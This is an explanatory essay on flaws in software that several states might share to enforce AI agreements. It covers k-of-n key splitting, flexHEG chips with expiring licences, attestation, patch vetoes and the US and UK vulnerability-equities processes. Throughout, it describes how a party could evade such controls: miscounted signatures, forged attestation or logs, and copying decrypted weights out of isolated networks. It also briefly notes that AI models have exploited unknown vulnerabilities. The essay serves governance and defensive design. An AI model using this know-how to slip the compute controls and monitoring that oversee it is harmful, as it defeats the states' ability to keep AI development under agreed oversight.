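# Hoarded Vulnerabilities and Emergency Patching in AI Enforcement Software Shared by States

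## What a flaw in shared enforcement software would give the state that finds it

Shared enforcement software is the programs and firmware (the low-level code inside devices such as chips) that several states would use to carry out joint decisions about an advanced AI system. Suppose a group of governments agrees that nobody may run a certain model without the group's consent. Software would then do most of the work of counting the consents, releasing the decryption keys and stopping the chips if consent is missing, and large software contains mistakes.

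Some of those mistakes are vulnerabilities, or flaws, which let someone make the software do what its rules forbid. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Security engineers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it and so cannot patch it. A criminal or a researcher might find a flaw in ordinary software, but in a jointly run AI project the finder might be one of the governments that the software is supposed to bind.

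No group of states runs a system of this kind. Governments have so far issued statements. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. In November the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added language about collective responsibility. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a far stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

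### A draft with nine founders

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a concrete design. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a person can do, and more cheaply. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026)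 explains that the voting rules are split this way because other countries need real influence over only a few decisions.

Two technical devices would back up that influence in case the United States takes full control of the project's data centres once AGI exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy of them has the model. The project would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders agree. The data centres, half of them in the United States, would also have shut-off switches accessible to the leaders of every founding state.

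Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". In its footnotes, the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, acknowledges that the United States might well refuse shared switches and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. The author is now more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable and does not currently plan to take the work further. The draft does not name anyone to write, update or repair the software.

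The two-thirds rule for decryption is a form of k-of-n approval, in which an action goes ahead only when at least k of n named parties have approved it. Here k is six and n is nine, the number of founders. The footnotes suggest splitting the key with Shamir's secret sharing, which *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) applies to industrial plants that coordinate without showing each other their data. The project would pick a random polynomial f of degree five whose constant term, f(0), is the decryption key, and give founder number i the value f(i). Any six founders could combine their values to recover the polynomial and therefore the key, but five would learn nothing about the key because their values fit every possible key equally well.

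Related methods already work on a small scale. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites fit a statistical model together, and all three must contribute to decrypt each combined result. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys twenty mechanisms and gives multiparty control of AI training runs the lowest of four feasibility grades, "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

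Programmers also need one exact rule, which the draft doesn't give them. Its main text requires two-thirds of both the votes and the founders for a major decision, while the treaty text in its appendix mentions only the votes. The decryption rule counts only founders, so read literally it would let six states decrypt the weights without the United States, even though the United States has 52% of the votes and could block any two-thirds vote. Programmers would have to resolve ambiguities that diplomats can leave open for years, and a mistake in resolving them would be a vulnerability.

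The problem extends beyond Forethought's draft. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four include shut-off switches, four require an authority's approval before training, and three rely on licences that the chip's firmware checks. All three measures depend to some degree on code that several governments would have to trust.

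### Where a flaw could sit, and what it is worth

Nearly everything else in the software depends on signature checking. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The software counts valid signatures from different members and acts when it has enough. The same kind of check controls what code a chip will load. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes secure boot as meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. A state that found a way to get an order through with too few signatures could decrypt without the other members, or install its own version of the software that ignores the rules.

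A state that finds a flaw could also turn off other people's machines. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its signed licence expires. Depending on the flaw, the finder could run its own chips without a licence or stop a rival's. States already object to remote shut-off because it gives whoever controls it political leverage, and the usual response is to require several governments to approve each use. A flaw in how the software counts approvals would let the finder bypass that requirement.

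Flaws in key handling put the weights themselves at risk. Splitting the key protects a stored file, but chips ordinarily need the weights in readable form, so once six founders have agreed, the decrypted model sits in memory. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) addresses this by confining weights to isolated networks that run only authorised software and limit how much data can leave. A flaw in that software could let the state that finds it copy the weights out, perhaps slowly. This is probably the worst outcome, since no later patch can retrieve the copy and the state can run it on chips that nobody monitors.

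Workload rules decide which jobs may run. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, forbids members to train a model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approves. If a flaw makes the software miscount operations or classify a forbidden training run as permitted work, the state that finds it can exceed the limit while everyone else keeps to it. Disguised jobs are hard to recognise even without a bug, and Baker and colleagues list identifying deliberately obscured weights and data as an unsolved problem.

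Remote attestation is a cryptographic report from a device about which software it is running. A state that finds a flaw in this system can fake compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. Some designs have a chip prove its location by signing messages with a private key stored inside it. A state that extracts the key can produce the same messages from anywhere, so they no longer show where the chip is.

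A flaw in logging, the record of what ran and who approved it, could let a state delete or forge entries. Deleting entries would hide the state's use of any of the other flaws, though it would give it no new power over the weights or the chips. Forging entries could make another member look guilty.

Such flaws seem likely, given the record of the hardware that these schemes would build on. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, which protect data in use and anchor attestation. They also mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. Discovering a flaw gives people a chance to repair it, and some firmware can be patched, but flaws in the silicon usually remain until someone replaces the chip. Baker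 and colleagues estimate that replacing four million high-end AI chips would cost $120 billion.

Koopmanschap and Barten worry less about software failures because they would keep every chip in monitored buildings where an operator can cut the power. That is a good reason to keep a physical switch that does not depend on the shared code. But the switch helps only if someone notices that something is wrong, and a state that secretly knows of a flaw has a strong reason to keep the others from noticing.

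### What attestation and reproducible builds can prove

An obvious safeguard is to make everyone prove that they run the agreed code. The technology for this is fairly well understood, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Members can check in two steps that a chip has loaded the program built from the source code they share. The first step is to make the build reproducible. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into the machine code that chips run. Two compilations of the same source often differ in trivial ways, for instance because the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes those differences, so everyone who starts from the same source gets an identical program. Each member can then compute the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the program changes. The second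 step is attestation, in which a chip computes the hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result. The other members compare that hash with the hash of their own build.

If the signing keys are safe, matching builds and correct hashes are strong evidence that no member has slipped an altered version onto its machines, but not that the agreed version is free of flaws. If nine delegations review the source and all overlook an error in the signature count, every build will still match, and every chip will report the right hash despite containing the error.

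Uniform software also helps the state that finds the flaw a little. That state can build its own exact copy of the system, develop and test an exploit there without leaving a trace in the shared logs, and be confident that the exploit works on every other state's machines.

### The finder's choice

A state that finds a flaw can report it, keep it, use it, or tell selected allies.

Reporting a flaw means telling those who can repair the software, which here are probably all the members. The finder gives up an advantage and reveals some of what its experts can do. It may also have to explain how long it has known. In return it gets protection, because its own machines run the same code and whoever finds the flaw next may be less friendly.

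Keeping the flaw secret for later, known as hoarding or retention, has no visible drawback at first and can even look defensive. A small founder might worry that the United States will seize the data centres. The shut-off switches exist to address that fear, and a secret way to stop the machines would serve as a backup if the official switch failed. The United States could reason similarly about the risk of the others shutting down its half of the chips. Each would see its own secret as insurance and the other's as a breach. But a secret flaw stays open to anyone else who discovers it, and AI has made that risk more serious. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities.

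A state that uses the flaw right away benefits sooner but risks detection, after which the other states will patch the flaw and may leave the project. A state might accept that risk to copy model weights, since it needs to succeed only once.

A state that finds a flaw might tell its allies, and Forethought's membership list makes this plausible. Five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and Forethought chose them partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Decryption requires six signatures, so a flaw that lowered the requirement by one would let those five decrypt without the other four.

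A state that finds a flaw in the shared software has to weigh reporting it against keeping it secret. Governments already face a similar choice with commercial software, and the United States has a formal procedure for making it, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. With shared enforcement software, secrecy would also betray the partners who provided the source code, which is not usually the case with commercial software.

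### A patch tells its readers where the flaw was

Even if the state that finds a flaw reports it promptly, releasing a patch creates another danger. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which lines changed, can usually work out what was wrong with them, and can try to exploit the flaw on machines that still run the old version.

Building an exploit by comparing patched and unpatched programs has taken skill when the source code is unavailable. Experts have often needed days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do it. Even critical systems may stay unpatched for months or years after a fix comes out, so attackers have still had time to use their exploits. Capable agents would give them more time by building the exploits faster.

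The comparison is even easier in a jointly controlled system, because the members hold the source code and see the patch early. No responsible government signs code it has not read, so under a six-of-nine rule at least six governments, and probably all nine, would study the patch before any machine received it. The flaw would remain open everywhere during that review, and a member that wanted to use it could keep it open longer just by reviewing the patch thoroughly and signing late.

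The members could shorten the wait with an emergency procedure that needs fewer signatures or a lighter review. That would let a smaller group change the code, which the signatures were meant to prevent, and someone could use a false alarm to insert new code. Or the members could pause the system, without changing any code, while they review the code. A pause would also stop legitimate work, and members would have to decide who may call one and for how long. The problem is harder where the rules are built into the chips themselves, as in the designs behind *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), because a state whose signature is necessary for the repair may be the one using the flaw. Forethought's draft does not address how a repair can be quick and still have everyone's approval.

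## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and the member that can both break the rules and veto the repair

The most detailed attempt at that problem is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design for AI chips that would check what their owners do with them and, if governments wished, also limit it. The idea came from the computer scientist David Dalrymple. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a target of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The British research funder ARIA commissioned three longer reports, which followed in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and two companion reports by James Petrie and Onni Aarne cover the engineering and the international politics.

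Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case, the secure enclosure, with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. Data and instructions would reach the AI chip only through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt them, sign statements about them or block them. The enclosure guards against tampering by the chip's owner, which may be a hostile state with a laboratory. If its sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be open source so every government could examine it.

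Governments could use these chips in two ways. Under a verification-only agreement, owners may run what they like, but they use the guarantee processor to prove to other states what they ran. If the proof is missing, those states retaliate by ordinary means. Under an enforced ruleset, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden work. Vetoes matter most in this second case, because the chips may stop if governments fail to sign something.

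Nobody has deployed such a system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with the mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development after a manufacturer starts active work. Retrofitted parts or new firmware could arrive sooner but would be less secure.

### How a chip would decide whether to accept an update

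Petrie and Aarne give the approval rule as a short program. The guarantee processor stores a list of authorised signers, a public key for each, and the number k of signatures it requires. When new firmware arrives with a bundle of signatures, the processor computes the firmware's hash and goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips any signature whose supposed signer is not on the list or has already been counted. It checks each remaining signature against the hash with that signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid. The processor accepts the firmware once the count reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

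The hash ties all the signatures to one program, so nobody can collect approvals for a harmless version and attach them to another. The check for repeats prevents one government from signing six times.

The required number of signatures can differ by type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within an agreed range. Members could then tighten a limit on training runs quickly, while code changes would remain slow. The smaller majority would not help much with a vulnerability, because most repairs need new code. Having two thresholds also requires sorting updates by type, and a mistake in sorting could let a major change through with only the signatures needed for a minor one.

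An update can even change the list of signers and the value of k. Dalrymple wants this so that one government or a few could start the scheme and later admit others without making new chips, with "a quorum to change the quorum", as Dalrymple put it in the talk *flexHEG* (2025). But a state that got a single update through with too few signatures could install a list naming only itself, and the other members' signatures would then have no effect.

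Two further mechanisms deal with old firmware. Rollback protection keeps a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher version number, so an owner who has installed a patch cannot go back to the flawed release. It does not make the owner install the patch. To do that, Petrie and Aarne propose requiring each chip to get a fresh licence at intervals, with each licence specifying the lowest firmware version allowed. A chip would stop if its firmware was older than that or if it had run too long without a new licence.

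The owner controls what reaches the chip, so the scheme relies on licences that expire. An owner could block an order to stop, but blocking a licence would only hurt the owner. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Licences can be sent through any channel, including one-way links into facilities that let no data out.

The chip also has to measure how much time has passed. It could use a secure clock or count its own processing cycles. With a cycle counter, an owner might save up permitted use by leaving chips idle for months, so Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a check.

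### What an expiry date limits

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* builds the deadline for updating into the firmware. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign every update. Their public keys go into the guarantee processor when the device is assembled. Each update expires after a set period, for example three months, and the chip then locks until its owner installs a current one. The first versions might last only a month, since early firmware is likely to have more bugs. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the existing one.

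The expiry date limits how long an owner can ignore a patch. Suppose a release lasts 90 days. If the approvers sign a patch on day 10, an owner who wants to keep the flawed version can run it for another 80 days. If they sign on day 80, the owner has only 10 days left. For flaws discovered at random times, the delay would average 45 days. Monthly expiry would cut the average to about 15 days, but governments would have to agree on twelve signings a year instead of four, and someone could refuse at any of them.

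The limit applies only after everyone has signed, so it does not cover the weeks or months that members spend finding the flaw, writing the patch and reviewing it. Any extension adds its full length to the delay. The limit also does not hold if the flaw is in the clock or the expiry check.

In the same talk, Dalrymple said that rules should be updatable much more often, "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. That seems workable for a restriction that the members have agreed on and tested beforehand, but six or nine governments cannot review new code in ten minutes. With broadcasts that frequent, review would take up nearly all the time needed to get a patch out. Hurrying it would be risky, because hurried updates can do great damage, as the security company CrowdStrike showed in 2024 when a faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world.

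### One state with an exploit and a veto

The requirement that all approvers sign protects each of them from rules aimed at it. It also lets a state that may already be exploiting a flaw veto the repair. Aarne and Petrie describe two ways this could go wrong. A state might find a vulnerability that quickly compromises a very large number of chips, then withhold its signature so that nobody can change the firmware, leaving it the only state free of the rules. Or a state that has bypassed the controls on its own chips might refuse to sign further updates, so that everyone else's chips lock when their firmware expires.

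The outcome depends on whether the others can extend the old release. Suppose the approvers renew the firmware on 1 January for 90 days. Later that month, one of them discovers how to make its own chips ignore the rules, including the expiry date, and tells nobody. In February another member finds the same flaw and reports it. The patch is ready on 1 March, and every approver signs except the state with the exploit, which asks for more time to study the code. On 1 April the firmware expires. If no extension is possible, all the chips lock except those of the state that refused. If a majority extends the old release by another 90 days, everyone can keep working, but the flaw stays open until the end of June.

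The other members could hardly prove bad faith, because a careful government might also ask for more time. They would still be suspicious, and could demand inspections. They could also call for the power cut-off that Koopmanschap and Barten favour, with inspectors verifying that the hardware stays off, but the cut-off needs either the suspected state's cooperation or inspectors already in its buildings.

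Since the patch reveals the flaw, the other states could exploit it on their own chips. This would probably end the agreement and would take away the advantage of the state that found the flaw in January, although that state would already have had a head start.

One way to avoid the deadlock is to drop the rule that everyone must sign. Under a six-of-nine rule like the one Forethought proposes for decrypting model weights, one refusal would not hold up a patch. Aarne and Petrie consider such voting systems but expect major states to reject any in which they could be outvoted, since a coalition could write rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country. They say that when an update needs k of n votes, a state needs n−k votes to block it. The correct number is n−k+1, or four under a six-of-nine rule, because three refusals still leave six signatures.

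Members could instead keep the veto for rule changes and let a smaller group approve security repairs, which the thresholds in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would allow. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a repair, and a state that feared the others would want its veto back whenever they called a new restriction a bug fix.

### What each remedy would let someone do

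An extension stops one state from shutting down everybody else's chips. In the simplest version, any single approver can extend the current release. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could abuse this by publicly agreeing to a new release, then secretly signing an extension of the old one and continuing to use it in some of its data centres. Those chips could not detect that a newer release exists. If the new release was a patch, the state could keep its exploit working past any expiry date by signing repeated extensions.

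Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to extend the old release in secret but makes blackmail easier. If e of n approvers must sign, any e of them can secretly extend the old release, and any n−e+1 can block every extension and threaten to let the chips lock. With nine approvers and a threshold of five, either abuse takes five states. Raising the threshold to eight means a secret extension takes eight states, but blackmail takes only two. Aarne and Petrie note that with three approvers, even a simple majority rule lets any two make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this leverage, because weaker members could use it to insist on more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

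Remote attestation could reveal which members are still running old firmware. Each chip would report its version, and rollback protection would keep it from returning to an earlier one after the report. But some chips might never report, and a government could claim that they had been lost in transit when they were in a secret data centre. The other members could refuse to license the missing chips, but that works only if the chips require a licence and the exploit doesn't bypass that requirement. Attestation also cannot stop a state from deliberately installing updates late. For a short time after the others had moved to stricter rules, that state would be the only one able to break them.

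A more technical idea is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and refuse to sign conflicting updates or extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. This protection would be valuable because a state can prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign something requires evidence from every device that holds its key. However, the device could not make a reluctant state sign, and it relies on the same kind of hardware that the state is assumed to have broken. A state that can defeat the guarantee processors in its data centres may also be able to defeat the one that holds its key, and the other states would then be trusting meaningless serial numbers.

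Under the last remedy, a chip whose firmware expired would fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking. This would be a simple, restrictive set of permissions that nobody could take away. It might allow any computation on a small cluster, or let users run particular models that governments had approved as safe. A veto would then do less harm, because hospitals and businesses could keep using approved models while governments argued about the next release. Aarne and Petrie suggest that with a good baseline the members might not need extensions, and might even accept the veto as a way to ensure that frontier development proceeds only with everyone's consent.

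But if nobody can revoke the baseline, nobody can reliably repair it either. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that members could not patch a vulnerability in it without the users' cooperation. A state could reach the flawed code just by letting its firmware expire. A flaw in the baseline would therefore be the best kind for a government to hoard, because it would last as long as the chips. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow. A generous baseline would let states do dangerous work, while a strict one would make expiry almost as bad as a lock. Even a well-chosen baseline would keep the other major states out of frontier research for as long as the veto lasted, while the state with the exploit carried on.

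Abolishing forced updates would leave a similar gap, because nobody could make a user close a security hole. Users would install a new release only if it gave them more freedom, which would also prevent anyone from using an update to impose abusive rules.

These remedies all deal with what happens when a state refuses to sign or signs something in secret. They do not make it less likely that a state has an exploit. The reports' proposals for reducing that likelihood concern how the chips are designed and made.

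### Processors from rival blocs

States would help to design and build the hardware that restricts them, and Petrie and Aarne expect some to use the opportunity to plant weaknesses. A state might push for an enclosure that a certain kind of laser attack can defeat. Petrie and Aarne mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend an open design in which the participants justify every choice to each other, with bounties for outsiders who find flaws.

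If the blocs do not trust each other enough for that, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would follow the same specification, everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Exploiting a hidden weakness in one bloc's processor would not be enough to break the rules, because the other bloc's processor would produce a different output. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost could be tolerable, for instance if security rose from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

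How much this helps against an accidental flaw depends on what the two processors share. If each bloc writes its own firmware, a programming error in one version is unlikely to appear in the other. If both run the same firmware, as in Petrie and Aarne's design, the comparison can expose a bad chip but not a bug in the common code. In either case, the comparison would miss a mistake in the specification. The processors also share the part that compares their outputs, which needs an enclosure that everyone trusts, perhaps several nested enclosures from different makers. Separate firmware would also slow repairs, because a change in the rules would have to work identically in both versions before anyone could release it.

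Redundancy also makes sabotage easier. If two processors must agree, a state that can make one of them give a wrong answer can lock the device. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors and a two-thirds vote, so that the device can keep working when one disagrees, though they warn that a compromised processor might still sabotage the chip. Two hostile blocs may find it hard to agree on a third supplier that both would trust.

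*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks into each AI chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would take up little space. This redundancy should make physical tampering much harder, because disabling one block would leave the others working. It offers less protection against a design error, because every block of the same design would share the error and a firmware update could not change the circuitry.

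Dalrymple is more optimistic and thinks the software flaws can be eliminated through formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. He argues that a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA between 2013 and 2017 showed that software can be free of exploitable bugs, and that AI should make such proofs much cheaper. Formal verification is probably the best long-term answer to hoarding, because it would leave few vulnerabilities to hoard. But a proof covers only what the specification covers. Petrie and Aarne list errors in the rules themselves, such as a definition that misclassifies a forbidden workload, as a separate type of attack. The original plan for flexHEG assumed software without bugs and enclosures that nobody could breach. Petrie and colleagues concluded that no one could justify that much trust in a technology before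 it was widely used, and that early versions would also need physical inspections.

### Why verification alone may survive a hidden defector better

The same doubts led Petrie and colleagues to favour chips that verify but do not force updates. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion about international agreements. Any state can leave a verification-only agreement whenever it likes, so if one state cheats and the others find out, they can respond at once with their own unrestricted chips. Under an enforced ruleset, their chips would still be restricted by rules that the cheat had escaped, and the other states would have to find their own way round the controls before they could respond.

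The cheating state's head start under enforced rules is therefore the time it stays undetected plus the time the others need to free their chips. An agreement that relies on verification alone removes the second delay but does not speed up detection. Aarne and Petrie's argument assumes that detection is quick, but a hoarded flaw in the attestation system would let a state send false reports for months.

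Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to show why the head start matters. Two blocs cooperate under an agreement, and the value of continued cooperation to each is 1. If one defects, a race begins. Winning it is worth U, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. Let p be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the first to defect wins if it does not. Defecting is then worth U × (1 − p) × q on average, and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1. Solving for p shows how much catastrophe risk it takes to deter defection:

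p > 1 − 1/(U × q)

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 (U) and the first state to defect has a 75% chance of winning (q). Then U × q is 1.125, and states will keep to the agreement only if they put the risk of catastrophe above about 11%. Now suppose one state has an exploit that frees its own chips while its rival's stay restricted, which raises its chance of winning to 90%. For that state, U × q becomes 1.35 and the threshold rises to about 26%. A state that puts the risk at 15% would therefore break the agreement only if it had the exploit.

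| Chance that the first to defect wins | Catastrophe risk needed if winning is worth 1.5 | Catastrophe risk needed if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 17% |
| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |

If the others detect defection quickly and respond at once, the defector's chance of winning stays near 50%. With a prize of 1.5, verification alone is then enough to sustain the agreement, even if nobody fears a catastrophe.

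Two of the published results need correcting. The main text pairs a 75% chance of winning with a 10% risk of catastrophe, which narrowly fails the condition. At that risk, the chance of winning must be below about 74%, as the appendix correctly calculates. The appendix also states that cooperation is stable whatever the chance of winning if p is greater than 1/U, but the correct threshold is 1 − 1/U. For a prize of 1.5, the threshold is 33%, not 67%, so the printed formula is too strict. For a prize of 3, the formula is too lenient, because an agreement would count as stable at a risk of 40% when the true requirement is 67%.

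The model probably makes agreements look more stable than they would be. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would usually prefer defeat by a rival to a nuclear war or a takeover by AI, so losing should be worth more than 0. If it were worth 0.3, the risk of catastrophe needed to deter a state with a 75% chance of winning would rise from 11% to about 17%. The model also treats this risk as fixed, but a state far ahead of its rival could lower it by going more slowly and taking more care. A good exploit might therefore make defection more attractive by both raising the chance of winning and lowering the risk of catastrophe.

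Verification alone leaves all the members with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapses, they can turn them to forbidden work immediately and the race may be very fast. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger could discourage states from leaving. They also accept that enforced rules would be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a few hours, before anyone could respond. In April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible. That judgement depends on what AI systems can do in a few hours, so the members would have to keep revisiting it.

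In the game a state can only cooperate or defect, and hoarding a flaw is neither. A state that finds a flaw and tells nobody can keep following the rules and receive the full value of cooperation, while improving its odds if it later defects. The payoffs deter the state from using the flaw, at least for a while, but give it no reason to report it.

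## How the United States decides whether to disclose a flaw

American federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide together whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, police work or military operations. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The United States has published unusually detailed rules for this process.

The process grew out of a 2008 directive on cybersecurity by President George W. Bush. Officials wrote the first version in 2010 and kept it secret. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected much of the web's traffic, and the White House denied that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about it. Michael Daniel, then the president's cybersecurity coordinator, gave the first public outline of how the government decided whether to disclose a flaw. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow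 Brokers began leaking the NSA's hacking tools, including EternalBlue, which other hackers soon used around the world. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the leak to growing demands for openness. The result was the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually known as the charter.

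Disclosure is the default under the charter. An agency that wants to keep a flaw has to show an overriding interest in using it.

### From discovery to decision

The Equities Review Board meets monthly and has ten members: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense (now War). The FBI takes part through Justice and the NSA through Defense. The NSA also runs the secretariat, which receives submissions and keeps records, although the agency probably has more use for secret flaws than most of the others.

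An agency must submit a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. The agency sends the secretariat a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation. It must do this "as soon as practicable", while the other steps at the start of the process have fixed deadlines.

The secretariat then has one working day to notify the other agencies. Any agency that claims an equity has five working days to agree or object. If it objects, the agencies involved have seven more working days to reach agreement. If they fail, the board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the committees of the National Security Council, and ultimately to the President.

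If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw should tell the vendor within seven working days where possible. It could therefore take about two months for the vendor to learn of a disputed flaw, even without an appeal, unless the board holds an extra meeting. The board reviews a retained flaw every year until someone discloses or fixes it.

The charter also allows choices between disclosing a flaw and withholding it. The government can tell users how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw, restrict its own use of the flaw, or inform allied governments in secret.

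### What the agencies weigh

An annex to the charter lists four groups of questions for agencies to consider. The first and longest is about defence. Agencies consider how widely people use the product and how much they rely on its security, what an attacker would need to exploit the flaw, how much damage could follow, and how likely others are to find it. They also estimate whether the vendor would produce a patch, and whether enough users would install it to outweigh the risk that attackers would learn from it.

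The second group of questions covers the flaw's value to intelligence, the police and the armed forces. It includes whether the government has another way to get the same result, and whether disclosure would expose its sources or methods. The last two groups contain one question each. Agencies consider how public discovery that the government had known about the flaw would affect its relations with industry and with other countries.

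The charter gives no weights or formula, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

### Exceptions and disclosure rates

Some flaws never reach the board because agreements with companies or foreign governments can limit what the United States may disclose, and the charter accepts those limits. An agency that buys access to a device without the technical details can use the flaw for as long as it works. The FBI had already bought access this way in 2016, when it paid an outside party for a way into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. It explained that it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the technical details.

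Flaws that security researchers report for prompt disclosure are also exempt, because they are already being sent to the vendor. Misuse of a product's normal features does not count as a flaw.

The best-known figure on disclosure is the NSA's 2015 statement that it had disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. The figure covered only products made or used in the United States, and vendors had fixed some of the other 9% before the NSA told them. Trivial flaws counted the same as flaws that could give access to every Windows computer. The figure also doesn't show how long the NSA waited to disclose, and Reuters reported that the agency often used flaws in its own operations first.

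Congress has since required annual reporting. According to the first public report, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, ten of which it had already reviewed in an earlier year. This suggests that the annual reviews sometimes change a decision. The report did not give the number retained, so nobody outside government can calculate a disclosure rate from it.

### The British version

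GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, runs the British process. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies reviews each flaw, and an equity board that includes other departments decides whether to disclose it. Hard cases go to an oversight committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm. Here too the default is disclosure, and GCHQ may keep a flaw only for a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* adds a second ground for keeping a flaw, that disclosure could make the product's users less secure. Flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC are exempt from this process and go to disclosure, as the journalist Kevin Townsend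 noted.

The British process differs mainly in having outside inspection. IPCO, the office that oversees the use of surveillance powers, has had a statutory duty to oversee these decisions since December 2022. In 2019 its inspectors found that GCHQ decided carefully about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned how far the agency was assessing their combined risk over time. The same concern applies to any process that considers flaws one by one, since many decisions that are each defensible can together leave a country badly exposed. Technology companies objected, in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, that the people deciding seemed to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community.

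### Too many flaws for a monthly meeting

Daniel no longer thinks the American process is adequate. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the government must change how it retains flaws for offensive operations because so many vulnerabilities are being found with AI.

Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Most of those never went through the equities process, because the finders told the vendors or the public. But federal agencies can use the same tools to find flaws. If they found 10,000 in a year and disagreed about only 5% of them, the board would have 500 disputes to settle, or more than 40 at each monthly meeting. It would have to decide them by category or have software sort them first.

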